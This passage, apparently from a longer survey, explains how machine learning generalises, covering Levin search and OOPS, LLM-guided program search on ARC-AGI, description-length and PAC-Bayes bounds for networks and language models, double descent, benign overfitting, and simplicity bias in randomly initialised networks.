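Levin search can find useful programs when they are short enough. In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), Schmidhuber used a randomised relative of Levin search to find the weights of very small neural networks. The search ran programs that each printed a list of weights, rather than adjusting the weights directly. Each list was then loaded into the network and checked against the training examples.

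Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, repeated two of the experiments. In the first, the network takes 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs their weighted sum. The task is to count the 1s, and the only solution that works for every combination of inputs is to set all 100 weights to 1. The searcher sees three training examples. These give only three equations for 100 weights, so gradient descent has little chance of finding the right ones. For instance, if an input is 0 in all three examples, its weight gets no gradient and stays at its initial value.

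The programs used 13 instructions for a simple computer, among them "output the number at this address" and "jump to this address". In the fourth phase, the search found two programs that fitted all three examples. The first is 1, 0, 2, 0, where 1, 0 means "output the number at address 0" and 2, 0 means "jump to address 0". Address 0 holds the program's own first number, 1, so the program outputs 1 repeatedly until it has filled all the weights. The second program does the same with a different address. With the weights from either program, the network counts correctly on every possible input. The whole search took about 17,000 steps.

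In the other task, the network has to add up the positions of the 1s, so each weight must equal its position. The original method and the repetition both found programs for this too. A later re-implementation, cybertronai's *levin-add-positions*, explains that many weight settings fit three such examples but most fail on new inputs.

These results are striking for three training examples, but Schmidhuber chose tasks whose solutions have a regular pattern that his instruction set can express in a few symbols. A network with 100 unrelated weights would need a program that lists them all, and no search of this kind could find it. He limits his claim to "certain toy problems" where the search is feasible. *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, by Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber, later replaced the computer-like instructions with numbers that describe the weights as a sum of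 waves, an encoding they considered more natural and often more practical. As in the previous section, the language determines which networks count as simple, and here it also determines which ones the search can find.

### Reusing earlier solutions

People rarely search for a program from scratch, because they already know how to solve related problems. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) also reuses earlier solutions. It works through a series of tasks and stores the program that solved each one. It spends half its time on extensions of the most recent successful program and half on new programs, which can copy and edit stored code. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that come after it, which redirects the search as it runs.

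His main test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. Searching through sequences of moves is infeasible at that length, but a short program that calls itself can solve the puzzle for any number of disks. With 71 instructions to choose from, OOPS did not get past three disks in a week on a personal computer.

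Schmidhuber then had it start with an easier series of tasks, printing n 1s followed by n 2s, for n up to 30. After about 0.3 days it had found a program that called itself and worked for every n. With that program stored, it needed two to three more days to find a general ten-instruction solution to the Hanoi puzzle. The solution's first three instructions raised the probability of every instruction in the stored program, several of which were useful for writing a program that calls itself.

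| | Probability of the Hanoi solution |
|---|---|
| Without the earlier program | 4.5 × 10^(−14) |
| With the earlier program | 9.3 × 10^(−11) |

Schmidhuber estimates that the earlier tasks made the search about a thousand times faster and that it would otherwise have taken several years. He also helped the search considerably by supplying instructions made for the puzzle, raising their starting probabilities and choosing the training tasks himself. He points out that, without any earlier tasks, the solution would have had a probability of about one in a million in a language with only the seven instructions it needs. Earlier solutions did not always help, since those for smaller n contributed nothing to the general program for printing 1s and 2s.

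### A trained model as the guide

OOPS learns from the few programs it has found itself. A neural network can learn from far more examples which programs tend to solve which tasks. In *Algorithms for learning to induce programs*, Ellis (2020) argues that finding programs from examples is hard because the space of programs is infinite, so the learner needs a strong inductive bias, and because searching that space is generally intractable even with a good bias. He proposes learning both the bias and how to search.

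The gain follows from the formula t/P(p). Suppose a language has 32 equally likely instructions, so that each takes five bits, and the right program has 20 of them. Its probability is 2^(−100), and if the program runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10^33 steps to find it. Now suppose a trained model, given the task and the instructions chosen so far, assigns the right next instruction a probability of one half each time. The program's probability rises to 2^(−20), and the search takes about 10^9 steps, plus the time needed to run the model. That time can be large, since a modern model performs billions of operations to produce each symbol, but it does not grow exponentially with the program's length.

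The guide may also be wrong. If it gives the right program zero probability, a search that relies on it alone will never succeed. A searcher can avoid this by splitting the time equally between guided search and ordinary Levin search, which takes at most twice as long as either search alone.

DeepCoder, a system from 2017, guided its search in a simple way. A network estimated from a task's input-output examples how likely each operation in a small programming language was to appear in the solution, and a conventional search then tried the likely operations first. DreamCoder, which Ellis and colleagues developed a few years later, also changed the language by finding pieces of code that recurred in its solutions and adding each to a library as a single instruction. If a routine of ten instructions becomes one, every program that uses it becomes shorter and easier to find. DreamCoder alternated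 between solving tasks, extending the library and training the network that guided the search.

Large language models take this further because their training data includes a large amount of human-written code. A model assigns a probability to each token given the preceding ones, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole program. Researchers can describe a task to the model, have it write many programs, run them on the examples and discard those that fail. They can also show the model a failed program with its errors and ask for a revision.

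The guide affects which program the learner returns, as well as how quickly it finds one. When several programs fit the examples, Levin search tends to return one that is short and fast, while a guided search tends to return one to which the model assigns high probability. Testing removes programs that do not fit the examples, but the choice among the rest depends on the model. Much of the inductive bias is then in a trained neural network, whose own ability to generalise is what needs explaining.

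### ARC-AGI as a test

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks unusually well suited to program search. In its first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. A program that reproduces all the pairs is a candidate for the rule, and checking a program takes almost no time. The tasks are meant to be easy for people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the public with no special training tried each task, and at least two of them solved it.

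The 2025 competition attracted 1,455 teams, working under strict limits on computing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, lists a top score of 24.0% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per task, and 16.5% for the runner-up. The second prize for papers went to a method in which a language model writes and revises programs, then trains on its own attempts. *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks* won first prize with a very small network that improves its answer in repeated passes without writing a program. Explicit program search therefore has a serious competitor even on a benchmark made of short rules.

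ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with unfamiliar interactive games whose rules a player has to discover by acting. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from two test set-ups. Standard carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while Provider Adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. A model's score can therefore depend on how it stores what it has worked out, as well as on its ability to work out rules. Whether the model does anything like a search over programs internally cannot be inferred from the score.

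Some systems for ARC-AGI-3 do write explicit programs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a July 2026 entry by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati. In Tycho, a language model plays the game and can have a second component write a program that simulates it. The system tests this program for errors and uses it to plan moves. Another entry, Ryan Brown's Retrodict, requires any proposed rule to reproduce everything recorded so far before the system uses a move on it. In both systems, a language model proposes candidates that are checked against the recorded game, much as Levin search checks programs against training examples. Tycho's listed score is 100%, at a cost of $2,986, but that score is for the public demonstration games, which developers can study in advance, and ARC Prize leaves it to the community to validate such results.

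## Large models with a soft preference for simple fits

Levin search and its successors prefer short programs because their designers built that preference in. Nobody builds it into an ordinary neural network, but Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that large networks have a similar preference anyway, and that it is enough to explain why they generalise. On his account, a learner needs a very flexible hypothesis class and a soft inductive bias, his term for a preference bias. He concludes that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation, because decades-old theorems already cover this combination.

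### A polynomial that can fit anything

Wilson's running example is a polynomial with far more terms than the problem seems to need, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on up to a high power. Training minimises

(misfit on the training examples) + (sum of γ^j × w_j² over all powers j), with γ greater than 1

The penalty on a coefficient grows with its power of x. If γ is 2, the penalty on the x^10 coefficient is 1,024 times the penalty on a constant term of the same size. When the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, and the line has the smallest penalty. When the data curve, the higher terms reduce the misfit by more than they add to the penalty, so the polynomial bends. A polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty gives sensible fits to both simple and complicated patterns, and it can also pass through points that are pure noise.

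So a one-line model behaves as the networks did when they fitted random labels. Wilson also compared a degree-2 polynomial, a degree-15 polynomial and a degree-15 polynomial with the growing penalty on three problems, using training sets of varying size. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others throughout. A penalty that treats all coefficients alike does not have this effect, and Wilson thinks such a penalty explains a well-known textbook result that seemed to favour polynomials of intermediate degree.

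The same idea applies to architectures. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it must treat a pattern in one corner much like the same pattern in another. A softer design lets the weights differ but penalises the differences. Wilson describes one such method, residual pathway priors, which did about as well as a hard constraint on data with an exact symmetry and much better where the symmetry was only approximate.

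### Charging for description length

The classical formula for a finite class allots every function the same probability of a misleading training error, while the countable-class bound allots different probabilities to different functions. It uses a fixed prefix-free code that describes each function h in K(h) bits, and allots h a failure probability of δ × 2^(−K(h)). The weights 2^(−K(h)) sum to at most 1, as in Solomonoff's prior, so the total probability of failure is at most δ.

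For one function and n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε at no more than e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to the function's allotment and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all functions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The table works this out for 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and 95% confidence.

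| Description of the function | Largest gap between true and training error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 |
| 52.8 million bits | 19 |

The last row is the small Inception network from the random-label experiment, with each weight stored in 32 bits. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 19 is vacuous (it gives no information). A bound below 1 would require compressing this network to fewer than about 144,000 bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

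The bound depends on the description length of the function that training returned, not on the size of the class, so it can separate real labels from random ones. A network that fits 50,000 random labels has a gap of 0.9, which implies (with 95% confidence) that no description of it is shorter than about 117,000 bits. A network that fits the real labels may have a much shorter description.

K can be the Kolmogorov complexity of the function, which nobody can compute, or the length of any description in a code chosen beforehand. In practice, researchers train a network by any method, compress its weights into a file and put the file size into the formula, with a small addition to make the code prefix-free. The bound holds even if the code doesn't match the network's real inductive bias, though a badly chosen code makes it loose. As with MDL, the code could also favour strange functions, and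 Sterkenburg and colleagues deny that any theorem links the simplicity of individual functions to generalisation.

Wilson cites a 2022 bound by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who showed with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. To make the network's description short enough for this bound, they trained it only along a limited number of random directions in weight space. A short seed regenerates the directions, so the description needs only the seed and how far the network moved along each direction.

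### PAC-Bayes

An exact real number can take infinitely many bits to write down, and a network's weights are, in principle, real numbers. PAC-Bayes bounds deal with this by describing a region of weight space instead of a point. They use a prior distribution P over weights, fixed before the data arrive, and a second distribution Q, chosen afterwards. The price of Q is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from P, written KL(Q‖P), which is the average under Q of ln(Q/P). It is zero when the two distributions agree. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

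average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)))

If P gives each function in a countable class a probability of 2^(−K), and Q puts all its probability on one function, the divergence is K ln 2. The resulting bound is almost the same as the countable-class bound.

If a single weight has a prior spread evenly from −1 to 1, and any value in an interval of width 0.02 works equally well, the divergence is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If the weight has to lie in an interval a hundred times narrower, the divergence doubles to 13.3 bits. Networks in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, therefore get better guarantees than networks in sharp ones.

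Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to get what they believed were the first informative bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They started from a network already trained by stochastic gradient descent to sort handwritten digits into two groups. They then ran gradient descent on the bound itself, which widened Q around the trained weights as far as the training error allowed. The resulting bounds on test error were between 16% and 22%. The error on held-out data was at most about 3%, so the bounds accounted for some of the generalisation but far from all of it. The bounds also apply to a network that draws new random weights from Q for each prediction, rather than to an ordinary network with fixed weights.

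### Bounds for language models

A language model's loss is the log loss in bits per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Guessing evenly among V tokens gives a loss of log₂ V bits, so a bound above that is vacuous. For the GPT-2 models, which have 50,257 tokens, the threshold is 15.62 bits.

The theorems require a loss with an upper limit, and log loss has none. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues solved this by mixing a small share α of uniform guessing into every prediction, which caps the loss at log₂(V/α), where V is the vocabulary size. They treated whole documents as the independent examples. Because there are far fewer documents than weights, the models had to be extremely compressible. For a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and 124 million weights, they obtained a bound of 12.12 bits.

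The compression needed for that guarantee made the model much worse. The compressed model had a loss of 10.53 bits on held-out text, against 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2 small, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token, rather than each document, as a training example. Tokens in a text depend on one another, but the proof compares each token's loss with its expected loss given the preceding text, and a version of Hoeffding's inequality covers those differences. With up to 1.2 trillion examples instead of millions, rounding each weight to a few bits was enough compression. The guarantee covers new next tokens after passages from the training text, but not new passages. The bound reflects more than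 common word pairs, since models that predict from the last few tokens by counting got no bound better than 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2 small.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the number of active features in its internal representation, which is in the tens of thousands, instead of the number of weights. Its bounds are much weaker, and the one for GPT-2 small becomes vacuous when the calibration sample shrinks from 200,000 to 32,000.

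| Source | Year | Model | Bound, bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-2 type, 124 million weights, heavily compressed | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-2 type, 849 million weights, heavily compressed | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-2 small, weights rounded after training | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 2024 | LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 14.97 |
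| Lotfi and colleagues | 2024 | LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 14.97 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | 2026 | GPT-2 small | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | 2026 | Gemma-2B | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The LLaMA2 rows are evidence against the claim that bigger models are simpler. When weights are rounded to two bits each, the larger model's description is ten times as long, which makes its penalty about three times as large, and its lower training loss does not offset the larger penalty. But this method counts bits for every weight, whether or not training stored anything in it.

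Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computing. Their bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss on new text depends mainly on C, the length of the model's description divided by the number of training tokens, rather than on the square root of C, which is larger when C is below 1. In a typical case with three bits per weight, the bound allows a gap of about 2.6 bits per token on top of a training loss of about 2.9. The largest term is C × log₂ V, where V is the vocabulary size, and it stays constant as models grow if their weights are rounded to a fixed number of bits. The loss added by rounding and a term for how much the loss varies between tokens both shrink as models grow.

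*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter description of a trained model by recording how it learned instead of its final weights. The model being described, the student, generates candidate batches of training text from its own current distribution, using a known random seed. A teacher, which trains on real text, picks one batch, and the student trains on it. The description contains only the number of the chosen candidate at each step. Anyone who has the seed and these numbers can repeat the student's training exactly, without the teacher. Recording each choice takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits, so the description grows only where the two models' distributions still differ.

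This takes about one bit per weight for models trained at the 20-token ratio. In the formula of Finzi and colleagues, going from four bits to one cuts the largest term from about 2.2 bits per token to 0.5. The new bounds are tighter than those from a hypothetical four-bit rounding that does no damage to the model, and they tighten further as models grow. Larger models also needed fewer total bits to reach the same loss, which is the best evidence so far for Wilson's claim that size can strengthen a preference for simple functions. When Qiu and colleagues trained on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the penalty grew faster than the training loss fell, and the best bound came after about one pass. However, the description describes the student, so a model trained in the ordinary way gets a guarantee only through a student that imitates it.

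### Double descent

Description length also bears on double descent, the finding that most challenged the classical picture. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues increased the size of several kinds of model, including neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. Test error fell, then rose as the models approached the size at which they could just fit every training example, and then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Later that year, in *Deep Double Descent*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported the same pattern in modern deep networks. They also found that near the peak in test error, extra training data could make a network worse. Wilson points out that physicists had published the curve by 1989.

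Linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of features, shows how a soft preference for simple fits arises. With fewer features than training examples, the weights usually cannot fit every example, and the noise partly averages out. With equal numbers of features and examples, only one setting of the weights fits perfectly, and it fits the noise too. With more features than examples, infinitely many settings fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the minimum norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds this setting without any penalty on large weights.

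Suppose the true output equals the first of two features. The first example has features (1, 1) and output 1. The second has features (1, 1.1) and should also have output 1, but noise makes it 1.2. The only weights that fit both are −1 and 2. For a new input (1, −1), they give −3 instead of the correct 1. The two examples have nearly the same features, so fitting even a small difference in output requires large weights.

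If we add an irrelevant third feature that is 1 in the first example and −1 in the second, the minimum-norm fit has weights of about 0.52, 0.55 and −0.07. For the new input, with a third feature of 1, it predicts −0.1, so the error shrinks from 4 to 1.1. The extra feature lets the fit distinguish the two examples with smaller weights. But the fit also spreads the true signal over two features, although it belongs to only one.

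For features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, there is an exact formula for the part of the expected squared test error that comes from noise. In units of the noise variance it is d/(n − d − 1) below the peak and n/(d − n − 1) above it. With 100 examples:

| Features | Test error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
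| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

The formula also shows how more data can hurt. With 200 features, going from 100 examples to 190 raises the error due to noise from 1.0 to 21, because it moves the model towards the peak.

Noise causes only part of the error. The minimum-norm weights are a combination of the training inputs, so with 100 examples they can use only 100 of 1,000 directions. If the signal is spread evenly over all 1,000, the fit misses 90% of it. Test error falls to a low level in the second descent only if most of the signal lies in a few strong directions.

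Wilson explains the curve with effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. In a linear model and a deep image network, this number rises until the curve's peak and then falls. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2023 critique in which Alicia Curth and colleagues plot test error against an effective number of parameters. This restores the classical U-shaped curve for several of Belkin's methods, though not for deep networks.

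### When fitting noise does no harm

Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when a perfect fit to noisy data is harmless in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020). They studied the minimum-norm fit and ordered the independent directions of the input by their variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on. Two quantities describe the directions left over after the k strongest:

r_k = (sum of the remaining λ) / (largest remaining λ)

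R_k = (sum of the remaining λ)² / (sum of the squares of the remaining λ)

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these are all equally strong, and are smaller otherwise. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. If the true weights stay bounded, the error beyond the unavoidable noise goes to zero as n grows when

- r₀/n goes to zero, so that the total variance is not too large for the signal to stand out;
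- k*/n goes to zero, so that there are few strong directions compared with examples;
- n/R_k* goes to zero, so that the weak directions far outnumber the examples.

With 100 examples, five directions of variance 1, and a million weak directions of variance one millionth, the three ratios are 0.06, 0.05 and 0.0001. Each training input has a nearly unique pattern in the weak directions, and the fit can store that example's noise there. A new input overlaps with the stored pattern by only about one part in a thousand, so the stored noise hardly affects its prediction. In the strong directions, the fit is much like the one an explicit penalty on the weights would have produced.

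Overfitting still does harm if any of these conditions fails. For example, if the variances fall off as 1/i², k* grows in proportion to n, and the noise keeps affecting predictions however much data there is. Real images seem to lie between these two cases. Wilson changed some of the labels in CIFAR-10 and fitted the data exactly with a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical model that is not a neural network). The predictions on new images remained reasonable but got steadily worse as he changed more labels.

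Wilson says that description-length bounds also explain benign overfitting, but they do so only loosely. Suppose 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images have random wrong labels. Recording which images these are and their new labels takes about 39,000 bits, and any network that fits them all must contain that information. The bound on the network's error is therefore at least 52%, even if its actual error on new images with the same noise is close to 10%, the lowest possible. The bound includes all the stored noise, whereas Bartlett's conditions depend on where the fit stores it.

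### Do complexity measures predict generalisation?

If simplicity explains generalisation, a measure of simplicity should predict which of two networks will have the smaller gap between training and test error. Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, varying settings such as width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, and checked how well each measure ranked the networks by this gap. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some tended to rank the networks in reverse order. Measures of flatness, including several derived from PAC-Bayes, did best.

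These results weaken the simplest version of the soft-preference view, in which the minimum norm explains generalisation in deep networks as it does in linear regression. They fit the PAC-Bayes version better, but a measure can rank networks well and still give an estimate far from the true error.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Michael Gastpar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for models with far more parameters than examples, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained network can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. The argument resembles the no-free-lunch count. The labels could follow the trained network's function on all images, or they could follow it on the training images and be random everywhere else. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so the bound is the same too,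 and it must be far off in at least one. Even a bound that also takes the learning algorithm into account cannot be close to the true error on every source if the algorithm does well on some of them.

The description-length bound remains true because it does not have to be tight in every case. If the labels were random, a network with a short description would almost never fit them, and the bound can fail in those rare cases. For a network with a long description, the bound is loose even if the network generalises perfectly. Such a bound is therefore useful only if real data have patterns that networks can describe briefly. Wilson thinks they do, and cites work suggesting that real data and trained networks both tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity.

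The bound also uses a description length measured after training, so it does not explain why training found a function with a short description when the same architecture can represent so many with long ones. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger preference for compressible functions. His main suggestion is that, as a network gains weights, the settings that fit well and generalise fill a growing share of the space that training searches.

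## How much of weight space simple functions occupy

The volume hypothesis is that weight settings that generalise well fill most of the space of settings with no training error. This would hold if simple functions occupied most of that space and the true pattern were also simple. The preference for simple functions would then come from the architecture rather than from the training process.

### The prior over functions

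The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function that the network computes with them. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output. Drawing the weights at random therefore gives a prior over functions:

P(f) = the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f

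If weights are drawn uniformly from some region of weight space, P(f) is the fraction of that region's volume in which the network computes the function f. A learner that kept drawing weights until the network fitted every training example would select each fitting function with probability proportional to P(f).

A single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, is small enough to work out by hand. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings, and there are 16 possible functions of the two inputs.

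| Function | Settings that give it | P(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 | 44% |
| Always 1 | 4 | 15% |
| Eleven others, including "both inputs are 1" and "at least one is 1" | 1 each | 4% each |
| "Exactly one input is 1", its opposite, and "not both are 1" | 0 | 0% |

Choosing settings uniformly at random produces some functions much more often than others, and the two most common functions are the simplest. But simplicity doesn't determine the probabilities. "Always 0" and "always 1" are equally simple, yet "always 0" is three times as common because the unit outputs 0 when the sum is exactly zero. "Exactly one input is 1" is also easy to describe, but no setting computes it.

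### Why probable functions must be simple

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a bound that two of them had recently helped to derive for input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, such as the compressed size of a list of f's outputs. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f.

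The bound holds because a probable function is easy to describe with the help of the map. Suppose a program contains the architecture and the distribution of the weights, though not any particular weights. It can work out P(f) for every function (the argument assumes a finite number of settings, as on any real computer). An efficient code then needs only about log₂(1/P(f)) bits to pick out f, so

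true Kolmogorov complexity of f ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + (bits to describe the map)

A function that turns up once in a thousand draws can therefore be described with only about ten bits more than it takes to describe the map. Rearranging gives the bound with a = 1 and b equal to the length of the map's description, which is short because an architecture repeats a few operations many times.

The argument does not show that simple functions are common. A function that random networks almost never compute may still have a short description, because going through the network is only one way to describe f. Even a map that gave every function the same share would satisfy the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not prove that any map is biased, only that any bias that exists will follow the bound. Whether simple functions are common therefore has to be tested.

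### Ten billion random networks

The main test used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. The hidden units were ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. Seven binary inputs can take 128 combinations of values, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions, and the network can represent almost all of them.

They drew up to ten billion weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared again and again, whereas if all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be below one in 10^18. The probability of the function ranked r was close to 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can cover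 only about the top ten orders of magnitude. The rest is extrapolation, though the formula fitted the observed frequencies without any adjustable constants.

All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure from file compression that roughly counts the distinct patterns in a string (here, the function's 128 outputs). They also tended to have short Boolean expressions. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. For a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the probability of a labelling was also closely related to its complexity, measured here by how many images lay close to a boundary between labels.

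These results show that there is a bias in the prior, but not that the bias causes generalisation. Every network in the main experiment had much the same bias, so some other property they shared could have caused the generalisation.

### Weakening the bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the bias by changing the standard deviation, σ, of the bell curve from which they drew the weights. They kept the seven binary inputs but used ten layers of width 40 and tanh units, which squash any signal into the range from −1 to 1. With large σ, a tanh network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. They made 100 million draws at each setting, with σ ranging from 1 to 8, and found that the preference for functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity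 weakened as σ rose. In ReLU networks, this preference barely changed.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. The networks with σ = 8 generalised much worse than those with σ = 1 when the target was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked uniformly at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training set did no better than chance on any target. The function the networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target with σ = 1 and more complex with σ = 8.

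What makes this surprising is that the σ = 8 networks still had a huge preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that they computed each of the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as the average function. But the average probability is only 2^(−128), so even one of these favoured functions would turn up only about three times in 10^14 draws. The preference is too weak because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the probability of all of them together is proportional to

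2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

With α = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. With α = 0.9, functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20, although each one is far less likely. The σ = 1 networks had a nearly flat distribution over complexity, while the σ = 8 networks mostly computed complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues also tested the classical remedy of a small hypothesis class. They trained on 100 of the 128 inputs and discarded any solution above a chosen complexity limit. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity made the even-handed learner steadily worse but hardly affected the networks with σ = 1. A strong enough preference for simple functions makes a limit on capacity unnecessary, much as it does for Wilson's penalised polynomial.

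They also used the prior to predict the outcome of training. A function that errs on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m, so its probability after training should be roughly proportional to P(f) × (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on a quarter of the inputs has about a one in 100 million chance of fitting them all. It would need a prior about 100 million times as large as the target's to be an equally likely result. When functions were grouped by complexity, these predictions closely matched what gradient descent found for several targets and training-set sizes.

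The evidence from real images is less direct, because the systems were too large for the team to repeat the prediction. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also generalised worse as σ or the number of layers grew, and larger σ also made random networks more complex. The team limits its claim to why large networks generalise at all. They treat why one architecture beats another as a separate question, and they suspect that gradient descent adds useful biases of its own.

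### Activation functions and the preferred complexity

The chaotic regime shows that not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined which components produce the bias. They gave networks random weights, computed the outputs on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting function in three ways: the share of high frequencies in its Fourier transform, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and its Lempel–Ziv complexity. The three measures were closely correlated.

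Virtually all random networks with ReLU units had low complexity, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with both. Multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and bias by ten multiplies its output by ten without changing its shape, but the same change in a tanh unit can turn a gentle slope into nearly a step. Width had no effect. Two common design features, residual connections (which carry a layer's input past the layer) and layer normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network), kept complexity low or stopped it from growing with the weights. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity.

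The same pattern appeared in untrained copies of the language model GPT-2, each of which generated 100 tokens from a random starting token. The sequences were fairly repetitive with the standard units, more complex with tanh or sine units, and less complex with ReLUs.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its weights directly set the strength of each wave. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but with random weights its functions look like white noise, and the team found the network practically useless.

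A bias towards low complexity makes it harder to generalise when the target function has high frequencies. In one task, the input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on whether the remainder when their sum is divided by M is at most M/2. The smaller M is, the more often the label switches as the sum grows. A ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it could fit the training set perfectly and still failed on new inputs. Some networks with units other than ReLUs learned all three versions after the researchers tuned the size of their internal signals.

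This result limits what "simple" can mean here. The rule for M = 4 takes one line of code, so its Kolmogorov complexity is about as low as that of the rule for M = 10. The ReLU network's preference in this task follows frequency rather than program length. No single measure seems to capture the bias fully, since some kinds of unit failed on the tasks even after tuning.

### Why a wide network often computes a narrow one

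These experiments measure the prior but don't explain why simple functions are common in it. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) give one reason in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. They prove that a great many weight settings make a wide network compute the same function as a narrow one.

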